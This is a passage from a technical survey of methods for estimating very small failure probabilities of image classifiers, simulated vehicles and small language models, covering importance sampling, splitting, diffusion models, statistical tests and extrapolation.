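For standard Gaussian noise, a Langevin move from a safe input x proposes

x′ = x + (h²/2)(β∇s(x) − x) + hw,

where h is the step size, ∇s(x) is the gradient of the score and w is a fresh standard normal vector. The drift term raises the score and pulls the input back towards the clean image, in the proportions that suit the current distribution. An acceptance rule then corrects for the finite step size.

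Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the sample a random velocity and simulates its motion for L small steps, like a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are regions of high density. It applies the acceptance rule only to the end of the path. With L = 1, this is the Langevin move.

Random moves tend to lead away from the failure set. With a flat boundary at 4.75 and b = 0.3, the random move used in splitting shrinks the component towards the boundary by an average of 0.22 before it adds noise. At a boundary of 7.03, where p is 10⁻¹², the average shrinkage is 0.32, although most failing inputs lie within about 0.14 of the boundary. The gradient counteracts this shrinkage. It should help even more when the score depends on fine detail in many directions, because a random change to all the pixels will rarely keep the score high.

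Gradient-based methods also scale better with dimension in the classical theory for distributions with d independent and similar coordinates. The number of moves needed grows in proportion to d for a plain random walk, d^(1/3) for Langevin moves and d^(1/4) for Hamiltonian paths. For ImageNet, d^(1/3) is about 53 and d^(1/4) is about 20. These growth rates omit constants, and a classifier's failure set has a less regular shape than the theory assumes.

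### What the gradients gained

Tit and colleagues compared Langevin and Hamiltonian moves with random moves on the same smooth series and with Webb and colleagues' splitting method. They counted each gradient as two model runs.

For a flat boundary with p = 10⁻⁶, gradients helped with few model runs, but the advantage disappeared as the number of runs grew. At p = 10⁻¹², the gradient methods were clearly better at every number of runs tested. Random moves on the smooth series performed badly there, so the smooth series was not enough without the gradient.

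On an MNIST network with uniform noise of up to 0.15 per pixel, Hamiltonian moves gave accurate estimates with 10 moves per stage. Splitting needed at least 500 to reach the same average, and its estimates still varied much more between runs. With fewer moves, its estimates were far too low. The saving in model runs is smaller than the difference in moves, because each Hamiltonian move computes several gradients. Langevin moves were slightly more efficient than Hamiltonian ones, which the paper attributes to poor automatic tuning of L.

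The reference value for MNIST came from a much longer run of the Hamiltonian method itself. That run alone would be weak evidence that the value is correct, but splitting and random moves converged to the same value when they had enough moves. All the methods could still have missed the same failure region.

The ImageNet experiments used one image for MobileNetV2 and one for ResNet18, with 50 runs per setting. On ResNet18, splitting estimated p as zero even with many samples and moves. On MobileNetV2, random moves clearly underestimated p. The 2021 last-particle test used the same kind of moves, and an estimate that is too low produces a false certificate in that test, so the shares of ImageNet images certified in 2021 may be too high.

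Two images are too few to establish the size of the gain on ImageNet, and neither had an independent value of p for comparison. The method also needs some tuning, since Tit and colleagues adjusted the target effective sample size for each network architecture.

### Bridges between neighbouring distributions

Three years before, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, had used the same exponential penalty and Hamiltonian moves to test simulated vehicles. They estimated each ratio of normalising constants differently. The weights above use samples from one distribution to predict the next. Bridge sampling uses samples from both:

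Z_{k+1}/Z_k = E_k[√(r(X))] / E_{k+1}[1/√(r(X))],

where r(x) = exp(−(β_{k+1} − β_k)V(x)) is the ordinary weight. The square root halves the spread of the log weights.

For two Gaussians whose means are two standard deviations apart, the relative variance is 54/N with ordinary weights and about 3.4/N with the bridge estimate, which uses N samples from each side. In general, the error depends on the overlap G between neighbouring distributions, which is the integral of the square root of the product of their densities. If 1/G² is at most C for every pair, the squared relative error of the whole estimate is at most about 2KC/N for K stages, assuming many samples and well-mixed chains.

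Sinha and colleagues increased the overlap further with a normalizing flow that maps each distribution approximately to a standard Gaussian. An invertible map leaves the normalizing constants unchanged, so an inaccurate flow only makes the estimate noisier. This is safer than using the flow as the proposal in ordinary importance sampling.

They gave all methods the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the square root of the mean squared relative error.

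| Problem | Inputs | p | Crude Monte Carlo | Splitting | Bridge without flow | Bridge with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a rocket in wind | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Racing on a random track | 24 | about 10⁻⁵ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Gradients provided nearly all of the improvement over splitting on the rocket problem, but the flow mattered more on the other two problems. The hill problem has only two inputs, but its failure region is so irregular that splitting did worse than crude Monte Carlo.

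The racing networks received images, but the 24 random inputs described the track rather than the pixels. The simulator provided no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the scores and differentiated the fitted function. Their results support the approach on problems with up to 100 inputs. With thousands of pixels, the flow would have to learn a far larger map from a similar number of samples.

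### Sampling from a generative model

A generative model trained on real images is a richer input model than Gaussian noise on pixels. It turns a latent vector z, usually standard Gaussian, into an image T(z). The failure probability is then P(s(T(z)) ≥ 0), and splitting or sequential Monte Carlo can move z instead of the pixels.

The result is the share of generated images on which the classifier fails. Here p describes everything the generator can produce, whereas under pixel noise it describes one image and its disturbances. If the generator makes dark scenes ten times too rarely, their contribution to the estimate is ten times too small, however many samples one takes. The labels can also be wrong. A slightly noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but an image from the far tail of a generator may not show the class the generator was asked for. A search for misclassified images will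 favour such cases, because a correct classification counts as a failure when the label is wrong.

Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, trained flows on the outcomes of robot, racing-car and aircraft simulations and ran importance sampling on z. They argue that the latent distribution is easier to explore because it has nearly the same spread in every direction, while the outcomes can form narrow regions separated by gaps. They also replaced the failure set with the smallest latent-space ellipsoid that contains a set of known failures. The score then takes less computation, but the ellipsoid can include safe outcomes and exclude unseen failures. Their estimate thus depends on approximations of both the input model and the failure set. The simulated states had no more than about a dozen coordinates.

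*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) presents DireSMC, a sequential Monte Carlo method whose stages are the denoising steps of a diffusion model. At each step, the method shifts the mean of the sample's next position towards the rare event. The shifted and unshifted distributions are Gaussians with the same covariance, so their density ratio has the same simple form as the weight of a mean-shifted proposal and requires no further network evaluation. The method resamples when the weights become uneven.

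The estimate is unbiased for any choice of shift, and poor steering only increases its variance. However, it estimates the probability under the diffusion model as run with a finite number of steps. That probability approaches the one under the real data distribution only if the trained network is exact and the steps become infinitely small.

Subedi and colleagues tested the method on a mixture of Gaussians and on a climate emulator, where the event was extreme heat and drought in the region hit by the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. For probabilities from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, it was 9 to 1,413 times faster than crude Monte Carlo. The method applies to any event in which a computed quantity exceeds a threshold, so it could be used with a classifier's score, but the experiments did not include a classifier.

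### Diffusion models that only find failures

A diffusion model can also learn to generate failures directly. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) first trains one on random disturbances and the resulting safety scores. It then uses the model to generate disturbances meant to score worse, simulates them, lowers the threshold and retrains the model, much as the cross-entropy method refits a Gaussian.

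After 100,000 simulations of an F-16 with 1,200 random inputs, 69% of the generated disturbances caused a failure, and 98% of a set of known failures had a generated disturbance close to them. With a mixture of two Gaussians fitted by the cross-entropy method, only 34% of the known failures did. For a simulated lunar lander with 400 inputs, 67% of the disturbances caused a failure, although the failure probability is only 5.6 × 10⁻⁷.

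That probability came from 2 billion separate crude Monte Carlo simulations, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. The trained model generates failures but does not estimate their probability. Turning it into an estimator would require the exact density of each generated disturbance, and the resulting weights would have to stay similar in size across samples with hundreds of coordinates. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) also uses a diffusion model to search for failures of safety-critical systems.

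### SCARCE: scores from an embedding

*SCARCE* keeps pixel noise as the input model but changes the score. An encoder network converts each image to a short vector, called an embedding, and the embeddings of correctly classified and misclassified images form separate clusters. The score measures how close an embedding is to the misclassified cluster, for example by its position along a line between the two cluster centres. Ordinary subset simulation then uses this score.

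Crude Monte Carlo with a million draws per image gave an average failure probability of 4.03 × 10⁻³ on 100 MNIST images. The five best scores gave averages between 4.02 and 4.03 × 10⁻³, with a mean absolute error of 1.1 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per image. Conventional subset simulation gave an average of 9.6 × 10⁻³, and its mean error was 400 to 500 times larger.

This comparison provides little evidence about rare failures. At a probability of 4 × 10⁻³, crude Monte Carlo reaches a 10% error with 25,000 draws, while SCARCE took between 661,000 and 715,000 per image. The conventional method also overestimated the average by 140% after 447,000 model runs, although the formula for independent samples predicts an error of about 1% for that many runs. The paper attributes this to a badly set threshold that counted safe inputs as failures. The factor of 400 to 500 is therefore mostly a result of the badly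 set threshold.

The scores also depend on examples of failures, which for MNIST came from the crude Monte Carlo draws. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, a million draws would almost certainly contain no failures, so the examples would have to come from another method and might not represent other failures.

The number that comes out is the probability that an embedding falls in a chosen region. It equals p only if that region contains exactly the misclassified images. When the two differ, *SCARCE* proposes a correction:

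p = P(region) × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of inputs in the region that fail, and recall is the share of failures that fall in the region. The identity is exact, but measuring precision and recall requires labelled failures from the same input model. In the paper's tests on language models, a correction measured on one type of attack gave an estimate about 42% too low for another type. After the correction was measured again, the error fell to 2.9%.

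The paper also proves a bound that holds at whichever stage the user stops. With 95% probability, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability of the region, provided the estimated factors are not too high on average. The paper describes the reported probability as a valid upper bound, but the theorem limits only overestimation, so the true probability could be higher than the reported one.

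Embeddings are most useful where no natural score exists. An image classifier with accessible logits already has the margin as a score, so embeddings are more useful for language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) runs subset simulation in a latent space of prompts and scores the severity of the responses. Converting each latent point to the nearest tokens makes the score constant over small regions, which reintroduces a mild form of the flat-score problem.

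### How the methods compare

Only the two methods by Tit, Furon and Rousset have been run on ImageNet-sized inputs, and neither had an independent check at that size. In the table, the last-particle probabilities are levels for a test, while the others are probabilities of events studied in the experiments.

| Method | Input size | Smallest probability | Model runs | Uses gradients | Compared with |
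|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last particle, MNIST (Tit and colleagues, 2021) | 784 | Test level 10⁻³⁵ | Up to about 8,000 | No | DeepPoly verifier |
| Last particle, ImageNet (same paper) | 150,528 | Test level 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,037 to 1,537 on average | No | No other method |
| Gradient-informed sequential Monte Carlo (Tit and colleagues, 2023) | Up to 150,528 | 10⁻¹², for a flat boundary | Varied; 10 moves per stage sufficed on MNIST | Yes | Splitting, random moves |
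| Neural bridge sampling (Sinha and colleagues) | 2 to 100 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 50,000 to 100,000 | Yes, or from a fitted model | Splitting, crude Monte Carlo |
| DireSMC (Subedi and colleagues) | Climate emulator output | 10⁻⁵, under the diffusion model | 9 to 1,413 times faster than crude Monte Carlo | Yes | Crude Monte Carlo |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling (Delecki and colleagues) | 2 to 1,200 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, but no estimate of p | 50,000 to 100,000 | No | Cross-entropy method, reinforcement learning |
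| *SCARCE*, MNIST | 784 | 4 × 10⁻³ on average | 661,000 to 715,000 | No | Subset simulation, crude Monte Carlo |

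## Bounds and extrapolation when no failure has been sampled

A test in which every sampled input passes still limits how large the failure probability p can be. If n draws from the input model are independent, they all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent samples contain no failures, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure probability p with 95% confidence, because with any larger p a run without failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n. Neither bound depends on the number of coordinates or assumes anything about the model.

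The difficulty is the number of draws. The last column of the table uses 3 milliseconds per run, the time Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) measured for large ImageNet networks in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*.

| Upper bound on p | Draws without a failure | Time at 3 milliseconds per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 9 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 2.5 hours |
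| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 104 days |

These bounds hold for one image at a time. Among 1,000 images whose failure probabilities all lie just above 3/n, about 50 would show no failures in n draws by chance. A bound that holds for all 1,000 images at once with 95% confidence is 9.9/n, so achieving the same bound takes about three times as many draws per image.

When importance sampling produces no failures in n runs, the upper bound on p is much weaker than with crude Monte Carlo. The probability of failure under the proposal is at most 3/n, but p can be as large as 3/n times the largest importance weight of any failure. A defensive mixture that takes a tenth of its draws from the input model caps the weights at 10, so p is at most 30/n, ten times the crude Monte Carlo bound. The last-particle test reaches very low bounds with far fewer runs, but only if its Markov chain moves produce nearly independent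 samples.

### Sequential tests against a threshold

Often a tester only needs to know whether p is below some threshold θ. Baluta's group built PROVERO for this, using only independent draws. The user chooses θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If p is at most θ, the tool returns yes with probability at least 1 − δ. If p exceeds θ + η, it returns no with at least the same probability. If p is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

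The simplest approach is to estimate p to within the tolerance, which by a standard bound takes 12 log(1/δ)/η² draws. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 that is 55 million, even if p is nowhere near θ. PROVERO asks easier questions first. Telling p ≤ θ₁ apart from p > θ₂ takes

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × log(1/δ)

draws, which is a small number when θ₁ and θ₂ are far apart. The tool starts with wide intervals on both sides of the threshold, halves them while the answer remains open, and stops at the first interval that settles it. It divides δ among all the tests it might run, so the total chance of a wrong answer stays below δ. With θ = 0.1 and a true p of 0.3, it needs 4,246 draws instead of 55 million.

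Baluta and colleagues ran the tool on 33 MNIST networks with up to about 90,000 hidden units and on five ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million. It gave a definite answer for more than 95% of the MNIST cases, with a limit of 600 seconds per image, and 98% of the ImageNet cases, with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The formal verifier ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. The largest perturbation size at which the tool certified a failure probability below about 10⁻³ also gave a rough measure of worst-case robustness. Its average correlation with the smallest perturbation found by a standard attack was 0.86.

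The certificates are weak by the standards of rare failures. The stricter ImageNet setting used θ = η = 0.001, so a "yes" result rules out only failure probabilities above 0.002. About 2,300 draws without a failure would support the same conclusion at 99% confidence, while PROVERO used around 650,000 per image on VGG and Inception networks. PROVERO saves the most draws over plain estimation when p is far from the threshold, and needs about as many when p is very close to it. The ImageNet perturbations were also tiny, with a total length of at most 14/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this changes each number in a 224 × 224 colour image by about a thirtieth of one grey level.

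Every test of this kind needs as many samples as the table lists, because a model that fails once in 10⁹ draws produces no failures in almost every sample of a million. Stronger bounds need an assumption about the failure set or the score.

### Upper bounds for monotone failure sets

Suppose that if an input fails, any input at least as large in every coordinate fails too. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, call this orthogonal monotonicity. Under this assumption, if x passes, so does every input in the box between the origin and x. The union of these boxes is safe and can be built without sampling any failures. The region outside it is an outer approximation of the failure set, so its probability is at least the failure probability p.

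The boxes leave a jagged boundary with a great many dominating points, the centres that an importance sampling mixture needs. The method, known as Deep-PrAE, therefore smooths the boundary with a second neural network:

1. Label a first batch of inputs by running the system, and train a small ReLU classifier to separate failures from safe inputs.
2. Lower the classifier's threshold for calling an input a failure until every input it calls safe lies inside the union of boxes. A mixed integer program checks this exactly.
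3. Find all dominating points of the region that the classifier calls a failure, again by mixed integer programming.
4. Estimate the probability of that region by importance sampling with one Gaussian at each point.

Errors in the classifier can make the bound too high, but the second step prevents them from making the region too small. The last step needs no further runs of the system, because the small classifier determines which draws count.

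*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested a longer version on four problems. The first had two inputs and probabilities as small as 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian gave estimates about 50% too low, although their measured error was mostly below 5%, and splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. The Deep-PrAE bounds always contained the true value. For a random walk with ten steps, the upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

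The largest problem was a simulation of one car following another, with 15 random inputs describing how the car in front accelerates and brakes. The classifier reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. A thousand simulations, taking about 400 seconds, were enough to tell whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, which would have taken crude Monte Carlo 3.7 months. The paper quotes a relative error of about 1%, which is the error in the estimated bound and does not include the gap between the bound and p.

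For the car, monotonicity is plausible because harder braking by the vehicle in front makes a crash more likely. Arief and colleagues checked it by plotting two-dimensional slices through five of the inputs. They say the method offers no guarantee when the assumption fails, and suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that would make them satisfy it.

We have little reason to expect an image classifier to be monotonic. Brightening a pixel may make a 4 look more like a 9 if its neighbours are bright, and less like one if they are dark. The boxes would also be nearly useless in this many dimensions. One random noisy version of an MNIST digit has a lower value than another in all 784 pixels with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, so an ordinary passing test certifies almost nothing. A single box that covers all but a millionth of the noise distribution would need its corner about 6 standard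 deviations out in every pixel, and the classifier would have to classify the image at that corner correctly.

### Using a known Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the score can change per unit of distance between two inputs. If L is known and an input scores well below zero, nearby inputs must also be safe. Bernard and colleagues use this to compute upper and lower bounds on p for inputs in the unit cube, measuring distance by the largest change in any coordinate. They run the model at the centre c of a cube with side h. All scores in that cube lie within Lh/2 of s(c), so the whole cube fails if s(c) is above Lh/2 and is safe if s(c) is below −Lh/2. Otherwise, they divide the cube into 2ᵈ smaller ones and repeat. The cubes known to fail give the lower bound, and adding the undecided ones gives the upper bound.

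In Bernard and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where p is 2.1 × 10⁻³, four rounds of division gave a lower bound of 1.3 × 10⁻³ and an upper bound 2.2 × 10⁻³ above it. With d ≥ 2 inputs, the gap between the bounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), where n is the number of model runs. Halving the gap takes 512 times as many runs with 10 inputs and about 10²³⁶ times as many with the 784 inputs of an MNIST image. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate under the same assumptions, one of which is that the score is not too flat near zero.

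That result covers every input distribution with a bounded density. Gaussian noise permits a much better bound. Let L now limit the change in score per unit of ordinary distance, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and let −m be the median score of the noisy images. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then gives

p ≤ Φ̄(m/L),

where Φ̄ is again the standard normal tail probability. This bound does not depend on d, and a few thousand draws without any failure are enough to estimate the median. For a linear score with a flat boundary at 4.75, the bound is exact.

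The bound then depends heavily on L. For the one-in-a-million event, it rises to 0.9% if the available constant is twice the true one, and to 32% if it is ten times the true one. A valid L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, even at inputs the noise never produces. Slopes measured at sampled inputs give only a lower bound on L. In 2020, Baluta's group wrote that certified methods based on Lipschitz constants and linear approximations were limited to about 80,000 hidden units, with no guarantee that their bounds were tight. The ImageNet networks they tested were hundreds of times larger.

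### Extrapolating from the observed scores

Even when all sampled inputs pass, some come closer to failing than others. Extrapolation fits a distribution to the observed scores and uses it to estimate the probability of failure, which occurs when the score reaches zero. If the scores have mean −m and standard deviation τ, a Gaussian fit gives the estimate Φ̄(m/τ).

When the fitted shape is right, extrapolation needs far fewer draws than crude Monte Carlo. For the flat boundary at 4.75 with a linear score, the scores are exactly Gaussian, and 10,000 draws estimate p with an error of about 17%. Crude Monte Carlo would need 33 million draws for the same accuracy.

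Extreme value theory offers a less restrictive fit, using only the highest scores. Above a high threshold u, the tail of most common distributions is close to

P(s > u + y | s > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape, with an exponential tail in the limit ξ = 0. The extrapolation is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose u is the score that the top 100 of 10,000 draws exceed, the true tail is exponential, and p is 10⁻⁶. With 100 scores, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. If β is correct, an estimate of ξ = 0.1 turns p into 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and an estimate of −0.1 turns it into 9 × 10⁻¹⁴.

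More draws reduce that error, but they may not help with the main assumption, which is that failures are more extreme versions of the near misses. Take two independent standard normal coordinates and the score

s = max(x₁ − 6, 20(x₂ − 4.75)).

The first term determines the score unless x₂ exceeds about 4.45, which happens about four times in a million. A sample of 10,000 scores therefore has a 96% chance of looking like a Gaussian with mean −6 and standard deviation 1. Extrapolating from that Gaussian gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but the true one is 10⁻⁶, because nearly all failures come from the second term. Checking the fit would not reveal the error, because the Gaussian fits the sampled scores very well.

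As with splitting, this can happen with an image classifier if the near misses involve one wrong class and the failures involve another. Treating each class separately only partly solves the problem.

### Rare outputs of small language models

The most direct comparison of extrapolation with importance sampling is *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which used transformers with one, two and four layers. These models read a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of text) and compute a logit for each of 48,262 possible next tokens. A rare event occurred when one particular token had the highest logit.

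The inputs came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings or Python code, with 21 to 34 tokens each and every position drawn independently. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities with 2³² draws, about 4.3 billion, and then gave each method only 65,536 model runs. They compared four methods:

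- The first importance sampling method changes the token probabilities at each position separately. It multiplies them by an exponential of the average gradient of the target logit, much like exponential tilting for Gaussian inputs.
- The second weights whole sequences by an exponential of the target logit and samples them by Markov chain Monte Carlo, with gradients suggesting which token to replace.
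- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a Gaussian to the margin between the target logit and the highest logit.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition works on the network's last internal activations, a list of 512 numbers. It splits each sampled activation into one component towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. From n real samples this makes n² artificial ones, enough to reach 10⁻⁹, provided that the two parts are independent.

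Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the Gaussian fit. The Gaussian fit was barely better than giving the same answer for every token, even though its formula had extra parameters tuned to the true probabilities. The first importance sampling method did best on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to stronger interactions between tokens.

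They still see a case for extrapolation, because importance sampling requires finding an input that causes the event. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random immediately gives that hash's probability.

The ranking also depended on how they scored the methods. Their error measure is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities, which would not be available in a real test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that accepts zeros. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated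 the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

They also introduced a method that runs multilevel splitting on the activations instead of the tokens. It samples from a distribution fitted to observed activations, so it too relies on extrapolation. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because most of its errors were overestimates.

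In tuning, Parulekar and Liu found that fitting a Gaussian gave a median error score about five times that of fitting a heavier-tailed Student t distribution. Some of the remaining severe underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal strings, came from a poor fit in the tail rather than from too few Markov chain moves.

Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across prompts instead. A language model that samples its answers can respond differently each time, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method measures these probabilities on a small set of prompts and uses extreme value theory to forecast how the risk grows at deployment scale. The forecast depends on the largest probabilities observed and assumes the worst prompts in deployment follow the same pattern.

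Parulekar and Liu describe three other approaches from 2026. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then use importance weights to estimate their probability under the original model for a fixed prompt. Dorman and colleagues sample whole answers by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Wu and colleagues calculate the distribution of activations layer by layer, without sampling, and sometimes beat Monte Carlo on low-probability events. Their networks take Gaussian inputs, as in the noisy-image problem, but their weights are random rather than trained.

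### From tokens to pixels

The success of importance sampling in the 2024 experiment does not carry over directly to images. With independent tokens, the importance weight is a product of at most 34 factors, which limits how much small errors in the proposal can accumulate. For a noisy ImageNet image, the weight is a product of 150,528 factors, so these errors can accumulate far more.

Searching for failures is easier with images in one respect, because pixel values are continuous and an attack can follow the gradient directly. A text search has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient only approximates the effect of each replacement. The zero estimates on the rarest tokens may therefore be due more to the difficulty of searching through text than to a general limitation of importance sampling.

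Extrapolation from activations needs fewer changes to work on an image classifier. The classifier's last layer of activations often has far fewer numbers than the image, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition needs only samples of these activations and the final layer's weights. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tested it on images. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues fits less well because an ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same noisy image, so each input's failure probability is either 0 or 1. If every sampled input passes, only the margins can be extrapolated.
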